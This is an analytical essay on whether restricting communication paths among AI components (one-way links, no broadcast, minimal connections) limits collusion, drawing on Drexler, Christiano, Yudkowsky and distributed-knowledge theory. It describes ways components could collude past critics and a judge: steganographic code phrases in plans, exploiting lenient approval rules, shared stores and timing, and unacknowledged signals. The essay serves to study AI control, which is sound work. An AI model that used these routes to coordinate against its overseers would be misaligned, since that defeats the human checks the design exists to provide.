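# Communication topology among AI components: one-way data flows, no broadcast, and how far restricting paths limits collusion

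## Component graphs, one-way links, broadcast and collusion: the basic terms

In many AI systems, several language models now work on one job. One might write a draft, another check it, and others run code or call outside services. The system's communication topology is the pattern of which models may send information to which others. Designers mostly choose it for accuracy, speed or cost. One proposal in AI safety would also use it to keep models that nobody fully trusts from working together against the task. In this proposal, information flows one way, each model has only the connections its task needs, and there is no medium that all the models can read.

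Whether restricting paths between components limits collusion depends on what counts as a connection and what counts as working together. Published work uses "channel", "chain" and "collusion" in several senses, so these terms need defining first.

### A plan-review system with seven components

A component is a single AI model instance or other program with its own inputs, outputs and role in a larger system. Two copies of the same model with different instructions are two components. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, counts running instances the same way.

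The running example has seven components. Three proposers, P1, P2 and P3, each write a plan for the user's task and send it to both critics, C1 and C2. The critics pass the plans and their critiques to a judge, J, which chooses a plan and instructs an executor, E, to carry it out. The layout follows a pattern from the researcher Eric Drexler, in which generative models produce diverse proposals, critics help to select among them, and other agents implement the result. In his 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, humans make the choice with advice from AI systems. Here J makes it, so that every position in the graph is a component.

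The graph has nine links: six from proposers to critics, two from critics to the judge and one from the judge to the executor. Its seven components form 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs, counting P1 to C1 and C1 to P1 separately. Of the 33 pairs without a link, 17 go from a later stage to an earlier one, 8 are between components at the same stage, such as P1 to P2, and 8 skip at least one stage going forward, such as P1 to J.

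### Links, channels, paths and loops

A directed link lets one component's output enter another component's input, and not the reverse. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Agents to Edges*, write this down for a graph of language-model agents. Slightly simplified, the output of component v is a random draw that depends on three things:

output of v ~ f( instructions of v, x of v, messages to v )

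The messages to v are those its immediate predecessors sent, joined in a fixed order. The term x is information v gets from outside the graph, such as the user's question or a document. Links determine only the messages, so two components with no link between them can still have the same x.

A channel is any means by which one component's behaviour can affect what another receives, whether or not the designer intended it. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) use the word more narrowly in *MESA*, a method for ranking which connections most need protection, where it means only a directed link in the design. Reid and colleagues use it more broadly, to include a message, a call to a program or a file that two agents both use. A channel need not carry words. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with systems in which a small trained module turns the sender's internal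 activations into vectors that the receiver takes in as if they were text.

A path is a chain of links along which information can get from one component to another, such as from P1 through C1 and J to E. A loop is a path that returns to its starting point. Backflow is information travelling from a later component to an earlier one, which closes a loop. This would happen if C1 sent its objections back to P1 for a second draft. A pipeline is a graph in which information moves only forward, stage by stage, without loops. Mathematicians call any directed graph without loops a directed acyclic graph.

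The meaning of "acyclic" depends on what the nodes stand for. In the graphs of Lin and colleagues, each node is an agent, so "acyclic" means that no agent ever hears back. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses acyclic graphs, but each node is one turn by an agent. Since no turn can influence an earlier one, even a long argument between two agents is acyclic in these graphs. Arrows also don't always mean one-way communication. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private information leaks between agents, uses directed notation, but communication in its experiments ran both ways.

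A common source is an input or upstream component that feeds two components with no path between them. P1 is a common source for C1 and C2, and the user's request is a common source for all three proposers. Diagrams tend to omit such sources. In the study of latent communication, every agent receives the user's query, but the figure leaves it out for clarity. Lin and colleagues test a strict chain of four agents in which only an agent's direct successor can read its message, but all four receive the question.

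### The usual shapes

A handful of shapes recur. The table counts the links that each would need to join the seven components of the example.

| Shape | Who receives what | Links for seven components | Loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, next neighbour only | Each component hears its predecessor | 6 | No |
| Chain, full history | Each component hears all earlier ones | 21 | No |
| Ring | A chain whose last component feeds the first | 7 | Yes |
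| Star | A hub exchanges messages with each of the others | 12 | Yes |
| Tree, reporting upward | Each parent hears its children | 6 | No |
| Full mesh | Every component hears every other | 42 | Yes |
| Shared message pool | Every component reads what any has written | 14, all to or from the pool | Yes |

"Chain" has two rows because papers use the word in two ways. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), a chain runs from a design agent to a coding agent, a reviewer and a tester. Each receives the previous agent's output, with no coordinator and no return to an earlier agent. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) uses a five-agent chain in which each agent sees only its immediate predecessor's decision and reasons. Its ring, which it calls a "cycle", returns the fifth agent's output to the first, which then revises its answer. In the second kind of chain, agents receive more than their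 immediate predecessor's output. Each agent in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) sees the answers of everyone before it, and each speaker in *COOP²* (2026) broadcasts to all the agents that follow. The first speaker in a chain of seven therefore reaches the other six with one message, which is a broadcast even though information moves only forward.

In a star, a central orchestrator sends instructions to specialists and collects their results, and the specialists have no direct contact with each other. Because the orchestrator receives every specialist's results, it can relay one specialist's report to all the others. A tree extends this over several levels, with instructions going down, results coming up, or both. The tree in *Counterfactual Graph* passes the answers of eight agents up through four agents, then two, then one. In a full mesh, any agent may message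 any other. *Architecture Matters* uses a mesh in which each agent has a list of its peers and can delegate to any of them. *Corrupting Ties* uses "mesh" for a network in which each of five agents has three neighbours, and calls the complete version "fully connected".

*ST-EVO* (2026) classifies MetaGPT and ChatDev, in which agents play roles in a software company, as chains. It classifies AutoGen, a general toolkit for agent conversations, as a star. Toolkits leave much of the choice of structure to the developer. According to Li and colleagues, LangGraph supports directed and conditional workflows, and CrewAI offers sequential and hierarchical ones. Liu and colleagues sorted 851 recorded runs by each framework's declared structure. Of these, 430 used a shared message pool, 256 a layered pipeline, 165 a central hub, and none a decentralised mesh. The runs come from a research collection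 for studying failures, so the proportions may not match commercial use.

Elaborate graphs seem uncommon in commercial use. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that few organisations deliberately connect agents. Coding tools are an exception, since an orchestrator starts worker agents on parallel sub-tasks, forming a star graph. Some customer-facing systems have a router that hands a query to a specialist once, with the whole context, and often only one agent is active at a time.

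### Shared stores are broadcast media

Broadcast means one message reaching many components, either by direct sending or through a store that many can read. The store is easy to overlook because the components using it don't address each other. When P1 writes a line into the pool, every component that later loads the pool receives it.

On the graph, a store is a node with a link from each writer and a link to each reader. If all seven components of the example may write to and read from a common memory, this adds 14 links and gives each component a two-step path to each of the other six. These 14 links connect all 42 ordered pairs, which a full mesh would do with 42 links.

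Any store that many components can write to and read from acts as a shared pool, whether it is called a log, a cache, a long-term memory, a blackboard (an older word for a common workspace) or a code repository. The cache is perhaps the least obvious case. If it stores the result of a search by C1 and later returns that result to C2, C1's behaviour has affected C2's input. Reid and colleagues list such indirect links through a shared environment as a separate risk factor. Liu and colleagues treat a read from the pool as a relation between agents, and their software has to reconstruct some of these reads because the records do not always include them.

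Stores also keep data between tasks, so a note that E writes at the end of one task can reach P1 at the start of the next. This is backflow, even though no link runs from E to P1.

Whether a shared resource links components depends on which of them can read it and which can write to it. If all seven components write to a log that only a human auditor can open, the log by itself connects none of them. A reference manual that all of them can read and none can alter gives them the same information but carries nothing from one component to another.

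### The declared graph and the effective graph

The declared graph consists of the components and the one-way links that the designer intended. Common toolkits store it in the configuration, so the operator can inspect it before anything runs. The effective graph consists of the components and all the channels that actually exist. If P1 and P2 run on one machine and can both use its temporary folder, the effective graph has channels between them in both directions that are missing from the declared graph.

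Reid and colleagues describe the same gap in ordinary offices. Even when nobody has connected them, assistants that work for different employees interact through the documents, calendars and codebases they all edit.

Some papers instead distinguish the links that exist from the links that a particular run uses. Li and colleagues compute their measures on an "activated" graph, which keeps a link only if some component takes in its message before the system produces its result. Their activated graph is part of the declared graph, whereas the effective graph can include links outside it. They also assume that an attacker cannot modify the communication graph, so their measurements concern declared links and do not cover the temporary folder. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly separates the graph of actual exchanges at runtime from the more stable structure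 of the team.

A channel between two agents also doesn't guarantee that one will influence the other. In one run that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a reviewing agent used the message pool to ask for checks on interrupted file transfers. The testing agent had access to the request but wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers.

### Collusion and wanted cooperation

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, describes collusion as undesired cooperation between agents. The word "undesired" is needed because components in a multi-agent system are supposed to cooperate, but it leaves open who must find the cooperation undesirable. A commenter in a forum discussion titled *collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* uses social disapproval as the criterion, and adds that what people disapprove of is usually, but not always, harm to a third party.

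A narrower definition is more useful for a system with one designer and one assigned task. Collusion is coordination by some components toward an end that the system's designer or user did not intend and that harms the assigned task. The components that take part form a coalition. If C1 and C2 worked out an unintended way to divide the reading between them but reviewed the plans just as well, they would not be colluding, because the task would not be harmed. If P1 put an agreed phrase into a flawed plan and C1 dropped its objections on seeing the phrase, P1 and C1 would be a coalition. The definition concerns patterns of behaviour and their effects, and does not require a model to have intentions in the human sense. Reid and colleagues also attach this reservation to the word.

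Their glossary entry on algorithmic collusion covers agents that act for different people or organisations, so it would leave out a coalition inside a single company's system, which is the case that matters here.

Explicit collusion works through messages. These may be open or hidden inside ordinary-looking output, as with the agreed phrase; the hidden kind is called steganographic collusion. Tacit coordination is matching behaviour that components reach without exchanging messages. The distinction comes from the study of firms. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) recounts that, among firms, explicit collusion means secret meetings or written agreements, and tacit collusion means watching a competitor's moves and matching them. Watching still requires a channel, such as a public list of prices. Two components that match because they had the same training or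 read the same input need no channel between them.

### The proposal in three rules

Drexler's essay calls for a "sparse, thoughtfully designed communication graph" and for information to flow through limited causal channels, as one of several conditions that he expects to make collusion fragile. He does not single out backflow or broadcast there. Stated as conditions on a graph, the proposal under test has three rules:

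1. No backflow. Information never travels from a later component to an earlier one. In the example this excludes all 17 backward pairs, since each would close a loop. A rejected plan cannot go back to its proposer for revision.
2. No broadcast. No message reaches the components at large, and no store exists that many of them can both write to and read from. P1 does send one plan to two critics, but those are two named recipients on two declared links.
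3. No link the task does not need. A graph that satisfies this rule is minimally connected. It excludes the 16 remaining pairs, which the ban on backflow does not by itself cover: a single link from P1 to P2, or from P1 straight to J, closes no loop.

The rules apply to the effective graph, although a designer can write down only the declared graph. The designer must also use some judgement in deciding what a task needs. The example assumes that both critics must read every plan. If one critic per plan were enough, the designer would have to remove three of the six links from proposers to critics.

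## The argument that limited communication makes collusion fragile

Drexler argues that cooperation among AI systems to deceive their users would be fragile, and that designers can disrupt it by choosing which systems take part, what each one knows and how they connect. If people could safely question AI systems far more capable than themselves, they could use the answers to work on AI safety. Drexler is responding to the objection that nobody could trust those answers, even if some systems checked others, because all of the systems would cooperate in the deception.

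Drexler dates the idea to about 1990. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he recalled discussing AI safety with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee and told him to write the ideas up. The idea, summarized in a footnote in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, is that checks and balances among diverse systems can yield trustworthy answers even if no single system is trustworthy. It is part of a wider view of AI as many services rather than one agent. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 441* that Drexler has since published a short paper on that view, "Framework for a Hypercapable World".

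### Communication was a late addition

The first formal version of the argument is section 20 of *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report with the same title as the talk. It lists five conditions that help collusion, five that disrupt it, and five corresponding design practices. None of the fifteen items concerns messages between the systems, and the section has no communication graph. Its closest assumption is that builders can control what information enters an AI system during its development and use, which Drexler takes to follow from the nature of digital systems.

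In 2022 Drexler posted an expanded version on a forum for alignment researchers, with a sixth item in each list. Constrained communication and the sparse communication graph first appear in that version. The 2025 essay keeps all six items and presents the text as adapted from section 20, so someone who reads only the essay could easily mistake the communication condition for part of the 2019 argument. Drexler also became more cautious about the effect of adding actors. In 2019 he wrote that the potential for successful collusion falls as the number of actors rises, but in the later versions he wrote only that more actors *can* make collusion harder.

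| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Design habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Few actors | Many actors | Several diverse systems propose competing answers |
| Defectors | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete | Diverse critics, any one of which might expose a bad answer |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have different and often adversarial objectives |
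| Communication | Information can flow between any pair | Information flows through limited causal channels | Sparse communication graph |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions, observable actions | Single decisions, limited observability | Fixed models take each problem without any history |
| Knowledge | Common knowledge of the conditions above | No shared knowledge of circumstances that matter for strategy | Training gives each system what its task needs and often omits the general situation |

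Drexler calls the habits natural because a designer would want most of them anyway, to get better answers. He favours a sparse graph for an ordinary engineering reason, which is to minimise unwanted dependencies. Even in the later versions, his thesis statement cites diverse capabilities, knowledge, situations, objectives and roles, but not communication. The three rules under test therefore cover only one of the habits, and are stricter about it than he is.

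His argument is also about systems that answer questions, and the 2025 essay adds that answers may include plans. The original case did not include a component that acts in the world, such as the executor E in the seven-component example.

### The six conditions in the seven-component system

Suppose the proposer, P1, writes a flawed plan that serves some unintended end. To reach E, the plan must get past the critics, C1 and C2, and the judge, J. The graph by itself satisfies only one of Drexler's six conditions, the limit on communication, and part of two others.

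Of the 42 ordered pairs of components, 17 have a path from the first to the second, and all of these run forward, so no two components can exchange messages in both directions. The proposers cannot reach one another, and neither can the critics. P1 can therefore send a signal inside its plan but gets no answer, and C1 and C2 can't consult about how to treat it. As long as the effective graph matches the declared one, the components cannot make any agreement during the task that requires an offer and an acceptance. Drexler makes a similarly limited claim in the discussion of his 2022 post, that constrained communication can prevent coordination that needs new shared knowledge. Two models that learned the same code phrase before the task began could coordinate without new shared knowledge.

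Sparseness without a rule about direction would achieve much less, because a star is sparse too and its hub can relay anything to anyone.

The condition on numbers depends on how many components a coalition needs, which is usually far fewer than seven. If the judge J rejects every plan that draws a serious objection, the proposer P1 needs both critics to collude with it. If J colludes, P1 and J are enough, whatever the critics write. E could also ignore the approved plan and do harm alone. This would not be collusion, but separating the other components would not prevent it. A designer could enlarge the smallest harmful coalition by requiring a second judge to approve every instruction to E. Adding proposers would not enlarge it, and would give a colluding judge more potential partners.

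One commenter on the 2022 post gave a human example of this problem, saying that authoritarian leaders keep their inner circles small because a larger circle makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough people for a coup. Drexler, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that deliberate diversity can almost guarantee that AI systems fail to align with each other. The two points are compatible because Drexler's argument is about schemes that need everyone, whereas a coup needs only some members of the circle, and a larger circle has more people to recruit.

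J's decision rule determines which of these cases applies, and the graph does not show that rule, since the nine links are the same either way. If J drops a plan when either critic objects, one honest critic defeats the scheme, but a single faulty critic can also block every good plan. If J drops a plan only when both object, P1 needs just one critic on its side.

How much extra critics help depends on how diverse they are. Suppose each critic has a 90% chance of going along with P1's signal. If critics respond independently, two will both go along 81% of the time (0.9²), and six will all go along 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If the six are copies that respond identically to the same plan, the chance that all go along stays at 90%. Drexler accepts that a design must sometimes treat several copies as one source of information. Copies are common in practice. A contributor to *ChatGPT-4 is more unified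 than one would have expected from reading Drexler's writing back in the day* objects that all the copies of ChatGPT are identical.

The graph partly limits collusion that depends on repeated interaction. It doesn't limit the number of tasks the same nine links can carry, and Drexler's use of fixed models without history is a separate choice. But no message returns to P1 about whether its plan was accepted, so P1 has no basis for rewarding or punishing the critics on the next task. A shared memory that persists between tasks would remove this protection.

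Restricting communication also partly limits what components know about each other. P1 receives no message identifying the model acting as C1, but it may have learned a good deal in training about how such systems work. Adam Jermyn, who raised several objections to the 2022 post, pointed out that language models share a great deal of knowledge because they learn from a large part of all the text ever written. Drexler's 2019 report had already considered an extreme case, in which nearly isolated superintelligent systems infer that others like them exist and reason their way to colluding with them. He replies that systems this capable would also infer the existence of unlike systems, including adversarial judges, and would recognise that collusion is risky. This reply depends entirely on the systems being diverse, because if the judges were copies of the proposers, a correct inference would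 favour collusion.

### An existence claim with a universal claim inside it

Drexler argues against the claim that any group of superintelligent-level systems will collude unless they are aligned beforehand. A single arrangement that reliably avoids collusion would refute this claim. He therefore rules out replies of the form "I can think of something similar that won't work", which is logically correct because one failed arrangement doesn't show that all arrangements fail.

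Written out in full, though, his own claim has two parts:

there is a design D such that, for every strategy S open to D's components, S fails to produce harmful collusion.

This is an existence claim about designs ("there is") and a universal claim about strategies ("for every strategy"). A newly described route to collusion counts against any design in which that route is open, but not against other designs. Someone who builds the seven-component system needs the universal part to hold for that system.

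Drexler lists conditions that *tend* to disrupt collusion, without weighting them, and concludes that preventing it seems possible and practical. This is a plausibility argument for the existence claim. He doesn't specify a complete design and prove that every strategy fails in it, nor does he establish that a sparse graph is enough without the other five conditions, or how often designs of this kind would fail. In the title of section 20, he goes further than the existence claim by stating that collusion "can readily be avoided", which is a claim about how easy the task is.

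### Christiano's cookie thieves

Drexler relies on a remark by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in *On heterogeneous objectives* (Christiano, 2015) that the case for robust collusion depends on many implicit assumptions, which he could assess only if someone made them explicit. Drexler quoted this in 2019 and reported in 2022 that he had still seen no explicit argument. Christiano's essay also carefully shows how hard it is to block collusion one route at a time.

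He imagines two agents that each have a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth +1. If the other agent interferes, the theft fails, the thief gets −2 and the interferer gets +1. On any single day, an agent gains more by interfering than by standing by, so theft should never be worthwhile. But if each leaves the other alone, both get +1 a day.

Suppose that each agent values a cookie tomorrow at δ times a cookie today, with δ between 0 and 1, and that a broken truce ends all theft for good. An agent that keeps the truce gets

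1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

An agent that breaks the truce gets 2 today, one for its own theft and one for interfering, and nothing afterwards. Keeping the truce is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2, where δ is the agent's discount factor. An agent that values only today's cookie has δ = 0 and breaks the truce at once, which is the reason for wanting each agent to care only about a single decision.

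Christiano then rules out the agents' ways of cooperating one at a time, and each time describes another they might use. If the agents can make binding commitments, each commits to interfere only if the other does. If they can't, they can use tit-for-tat over repeated days. If they meet only once but can see each other's reasoning, each can commit itself by altering its own beliefs or policy. If they can't see each other's reasoning, they can use any observation of each other to communicate. If they observe nothing, they may still coordinate because each knows how the other thinks, depending on how their designers optimised them. He adds a stranger possibility, in which one agent simulates the other, and says there may be more.

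C1 needs a link from P1 to observe P1's plan, and by Christiano's reasoning P1 can use any such link to signal. The three rules can reduce the number of links and fix their direction, but they can't remove every link, because the components couldn't work together if none could observe another. The last routes on Christiano's list don't require a link.

His own reason for not being very worried concerns training. Say that a component f receives an input B and produces an output, and that ℓ measures how bad this output is for that input. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts f to lower ℓ on the inputs that actually occurred. For convex problems, in which every local optimum is also a global one, Christiano cites a guarantee. Over many rounds, and for any fixed alternative f′,

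Σ ℓ(fᵢ(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) ≤ Σ ℓ(f′(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) + a regret term,

where the regret term grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Both sums use the same inputs. If f′ is a version of the component that always stops the theft, and stopping it scores better on the day, training pushes f towards doing at least as well as f′. Leaving the other agent alone in the hope of better inputs later earns f nothing, so a truce gets no support from training.

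Christiano acknowledges that convexity is a strong assumption and that without it, training might produce components with goals of their own. He also excludes agents that pursue conflicting long-term objectives, and advises designers to assume that a system containing them will, as a whole, optimise some combination of the agents' values. He lists several design choices that should make collusion less likely, such as splitting decisions into smaller pieces and giving two learners nearly opposed goals, but he doesn't include restricting who can communicate with whom.

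After this exchange, Christiano and Drexler have the stronger case against anyone who treats collusion as certain, but their arguments are less reassuring about current agents. *collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that developers now train agents to coordinate on coding tasks too large for a single agent. That training rewards joint outcomes, whereas Christiano's guarantee covers components whose outputs are scored one at a time in training.

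### Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would be extremely dangerous by default, answered the 2022 post with what he called the standard argument. If twenty entities much smarter than their designers would all do better by cooperating than by all defecting, he thinks it is hubris to expect that the designers can make them defect. The entities might find a strategy nobody thought of, or use a simple one in which each simulates a range of possible others and cooperates if it expects enough cooperation in return.

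Drexler replied that this argument was not relevant to his proposal, and that dismissing promising approaches requires something like a theorem. Yudkowsky agreed that a formal proof was unlikely. He also accepted that relatively weak systems produced by current training methods might fail to cooperate, but asked how anyone could use them to prevent a stronger system from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that systems Yudkowsky would call weak could still excel at bounded work such as engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attack and defence. He said people could use them to build strong defences before more dangerous systems arrived. Elsewhere he insists that the collusion argument does not assume limited intelligence.

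Drexler has the better argument on whether collusion is inevitable, because Yudkowsky grants that exceptions exist and moves to a different question. But Yudkowsky is more convincing on whether cutting communication would stop very capable systems from colluding. His simple strategy requires an accurate model of the other systems but no messages, and Drexler's objection about relevance doesn't address it. Drexler's points about diversity and ignorance could, because both make the other systems harder to model. A one-way graph helps against this strategy only by withholding information about those systems.

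Another participant asked whether designers could give some systems the goal of attacking the others' work. Yudkowsky thought this might give at least one system a reason to defect if the two had exactly opposite goals, but that current methods are nowhere near precise enough to achieve that. Even small departures from exact opposition can leave room for collusion. Suppose C1 earns credit for each flaw it finds and P1 earns credit when J accepts its plan. Their goals look opposed, but both could gain if P1 planted an obvious but harmless mistake for C1 to report and C1 passed over a serious one.

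He also objected to the adversarial roles themselves. Critics that look for deception must reason about other minds and how they deceive, and he would prefer a system that practices neither. Drexler's design needs such critics, so it has this drawback however its components are linked.

### Deployed models, and the need for likelihoods

Jermyn doubted that anyone could meaningfully constrain communication between models that interact over the internet, and he expected many models to operate there because the economic value is there. Drexler restated the objection as the claim that, for *some* channels and given flawed security, *one* of the six ways of impeding collusion might not work, and he did not find that very worrying.

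His restatement is accurate but doesn't solve the practical problem. If E can post to a public website and P1 can read that website during its next task, the effective graph contains a path from the last stage back to the first. Drexler's 2019 assumption about controlling inputs then fails, even though the system's declared graph is exactly the one he recommends. The 2019 report includes a section titled "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed". His argument therefore fits systems that one builder controls and can close off. For deployed agents, Jermyn's argument is stronger. In 2026, a group of OpenAI agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had planned for them. *collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* adds that very simple measures could have stopped them, which suggests that precautions were missing more than that they failed.

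Jermyn also rejected Drexler's standard of proof. He argued that researchers have to choose which approaches to pursue, so evidence that one is more likely to succeed is useful even when it proves nothing about every case. He thought collusion among copies was reasonably likely and that nobody yet knew how to prevent it, though he did not claim that models which avoid collusion are impossible. Drexler agreed that these considerations need weighing. He added that designs with many components can complement efforts to make individual models trustworthy, and that a neglected approach deserves some investment because it is neglected.

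Jermyn has the stronger argument on this point. An existence argument is enough to justify continuing a line of research, which is all Drexler needed to answer people who dismissed it outright. But someone deciding whether to rely on a particular communication graph needs to know how likely it is to fail, and the six conditions don't include estimates of that.

### Large ensembles and two-player games

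A commenter on the open agency architecture, a related plan for assembling AI systems from many parts, takes a position between Drexler and Yudkowsky. The commenter agrees with Drexler that designers can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this takes careful design and a large ensemble. For an unconstrained two-player game, the commenter agrees with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as capabilities grow. The commenter's example is safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge.

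The comment is a judgement without a derivation, but it fits the analysis of the seven-component system. P1 and J can cause harm if they collude, and under a lenient rule so can P1 and one critic. By this standard, a designer should count the members of the smallest coalition that can cause harm, which makes this system closer to a two-player game than to a large ensemble.

The same commenter suggests restricting what a message can affect, as well as where it can go. Some search programs use guesses to decide where to look next, while a fixed procedure guarantees that the final answer is correct. If an AI component supplies only the guesses, bad ones can slow the search but can't make the answer wrong. The commenter regards this as a poor channel for coordinating with other components or for gaining influence outside the system. In the example, J could accept only plans that come with a proof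 an ordinary program can check. Even if P1 and both critics colluded, they could not get a bad plan past the check, provided that the property proved is the one the user cares about. For most plans nobody knows how to state that property, so the approach suits mathematics and some software better than the open-ended work the critics and judge were meant to assess.

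## What theory says components can know and agree on in a one-way graph

Drexler's condition on communication assumes that components need messages to build up the shared knowledge behind an agreement. In the 1980s, computer scientists proved exact versions of this assumption for networks of ordinary machines. Game theorists were meanwhile studying how much players can achieve without full communication. Their results put limits on collusion in the seven-component pipeline, but these are weaker than they first appear.

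### Learning a remote fact takes a chain of messages

Chandy and Misra, in *How Processes Learn* (1986), model a set of programs, called processes, that affect each other only through messages. A process's history is the sequence of messages it has sent and received and of internal steps it has taken. A process p cannot distinguish two possible executions of the whole system if its own history is the same in both. The definition of knowledge follows from this:

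K(p, b), meaning "p knows b", is true in an execution x if b is true in every possible execution that p cannot distinguish from x.

Under this definition, a process doesn't need a mind to know something. It knows everything that follows from its history, even if it never works out those consequences.

The main theorem is about knowledge of other processes' knowledge. Suppose that process n does not know b at some point, and that at a later point

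K(1, K(2, … K(n, b) … )),

so that process 1 knows that process 2 knows, and so on, that process n knows b. Then between those two points a chain of messages must have run from process n to process n − 1 and so on down to process 1, possibly through other processes on the way.

In the pipeline, let b be the statement that P1's plan contains a certain phrase. Once C1 has the plan, it knows b, and it knows that P1 knows b, because P1 wrote the phrase. P1 can't learn that C1 knows b, because no chain runs from C1 back to P1. C1 can't learn that C2 knows b either, because no chain runs from C2 to C1.

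Chandy and Misra also prove that a process can learn more about the others by receiving a message but not by sending one. The proposers receive nothing from other components, so they end the task knowing no more about the critics' states than they did at the start, however much they send. They can't even tell whether a critic is running, because without time-outs no process can detect another's failure.

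These limits apply only to what a process learns during the execution. If a fact is true in every possible execution, every process knows it from the start. If every component learned a code phrase in training, the critics' response to that phrase is a fact of this kind, so P1 knows it without receiving a message.

### Common knowledge and the two generals

Some joint actions need more than one level of knowledge. For a fact φ, Eφ means "everyone in the group knows φ", and E²φ means "everyone knows that everyone knows φ". φ is common knowledge if Eφ, E²φ, E³φ and so on without end are all true.

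*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses the coordinated-attack problem to explain why this infinite list matters. Two generals camp on opposite hills. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses, so neither will attack without being sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends a proposal to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A must acknowledge it, and so on.

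No number of messages is enough for the two generals to attack together. If no messages are delivered, they don't attack. Suppose that k delivered messages are too few but k + 1 are enough. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so that general must attack either way. Since the two always attack together, the other must also attack either way. Then k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

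Halpern and Moses prove two general results behind the puzzle. First, in any correct protocol, the attack is common knowledge when it happens. Second, if messages may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge that would not have become so without any messages. The second result also holds when every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long.

The generals fail because delivery is unreliable, even though their link is two-way. The theorem therefore gives no special support to one-way links, although these look even worse for would-be colluders because they lack the first acknowledgement.

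### Reliable delivery can replace a reply

In another example from Halpern and Moses, processor R2 sends processor D2 a message at time t. The message arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds, and both processors know this. D2 knows about the message as soon as it arrives, but R2 can't be sure that D2 has it until t + ε. D2 can't tell whether the message was delayed, so it must wait another ε seconds after receiving it to be sure that R2 is sure. Each extra level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds, so the two processors never reach common knowledge of the message.

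If every message instead took exactly ε seconds, and both processors knew this, it would become common knowledge at t + ε that R2 had sent the message. A shared clock would also make this possible, provided that R2 writes the sending time into the message and delivery never takes longer than ε. D2 sends nothing back in either case. Chandy and Misra's theorem doesn't rule this out, because their model has no clocks, and they note that most of their results don't carry over when time is added to the model.

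A pipeline could come close to these conditions. If a controlling program runs the stages on a fixed timetable that all the components know, P1 can conclude from the time alone that C1 has received the plan. But only the plan's arrival becomes common knowledge. Without a return path, P1 can't learn whether C1 will carry out the request in the hidden phrase. It can predict this if it already understands how C1 behaves, which is easiest when both are copies of the same model.

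Strictly speaking, no real system reaches common knowledge of anything new, because some uncertainty about timing always remains. Halpern and Moses point out that the same proof applies to people, since a father who speaks to his children can't be sure exactly when each of them takes in his words. People and computers still reach agreements, which Halpern and Moses explain by noting that most coordination doesn't need perfect simultaneity. They define weaker states of knowledge for groups whose members act within a short interval of each other. The inability to attain common knowledge therefore doesn't show that AI components cannot collude, since people can't attain it either and still conspire.

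### Public announcements and private messages

Theory gives a separate reason for the ban on broadcast. In the muddy-children puzzle, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. He then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no the first time. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes. Bob reasons the same way, so both answer yes the second time.

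The children could not have worked this out without the father's public announcement. It would not have helped if he had secretly told each child the same thing, because Alice would not have known that Bob knew it, and Bob would not have known that Alice did.

Halpern and Moses observe that when processors base their knowledge on the contents of one shared memory, there is no difference between what one processor knows, what all of them know and what is common knowledge.

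The proposal's second rule allows P1 to send its plan to two named critics. But if both critics know that every plan reliably reaches both of them in identical form, a phrase in the plan works much like the father's announcement. C1 then knows what C2 has read, even though no message has passed between them. To prevent this, a designer could hide the distribution list from the critics or reword the plan for each one. These measures restrict what the components know or what the messages contain without changing the nine links.

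### Near-certainty can be enough

The generals insist on certainty, but components that accept some risk need less. Halpern and Moses mention that a protocol can easily ensure that if one general attacks, the other very probably attacks too. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) formalizes this weaker condition as common p-belief. An agent p-believes a statement if it gives the statement a probability of at least p. An event A is common p-belief if some event F has happened such that, whenever F happens, everyone p-believes F and p-believes A.

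Suppose P1 sends C1 a signal over a one-way link that works 95% of the time. Let A and F both be the event that P1 sent the signal and C1 received it. Whenever this happens, C1 is certain of it, and P1 gives it a probability of 95%. A single unacknowledged message therefore makes the event common 0.95-belief. If both will act on 95% confidence, and C1 is known to follow such signals, they can coordinate without a reply.

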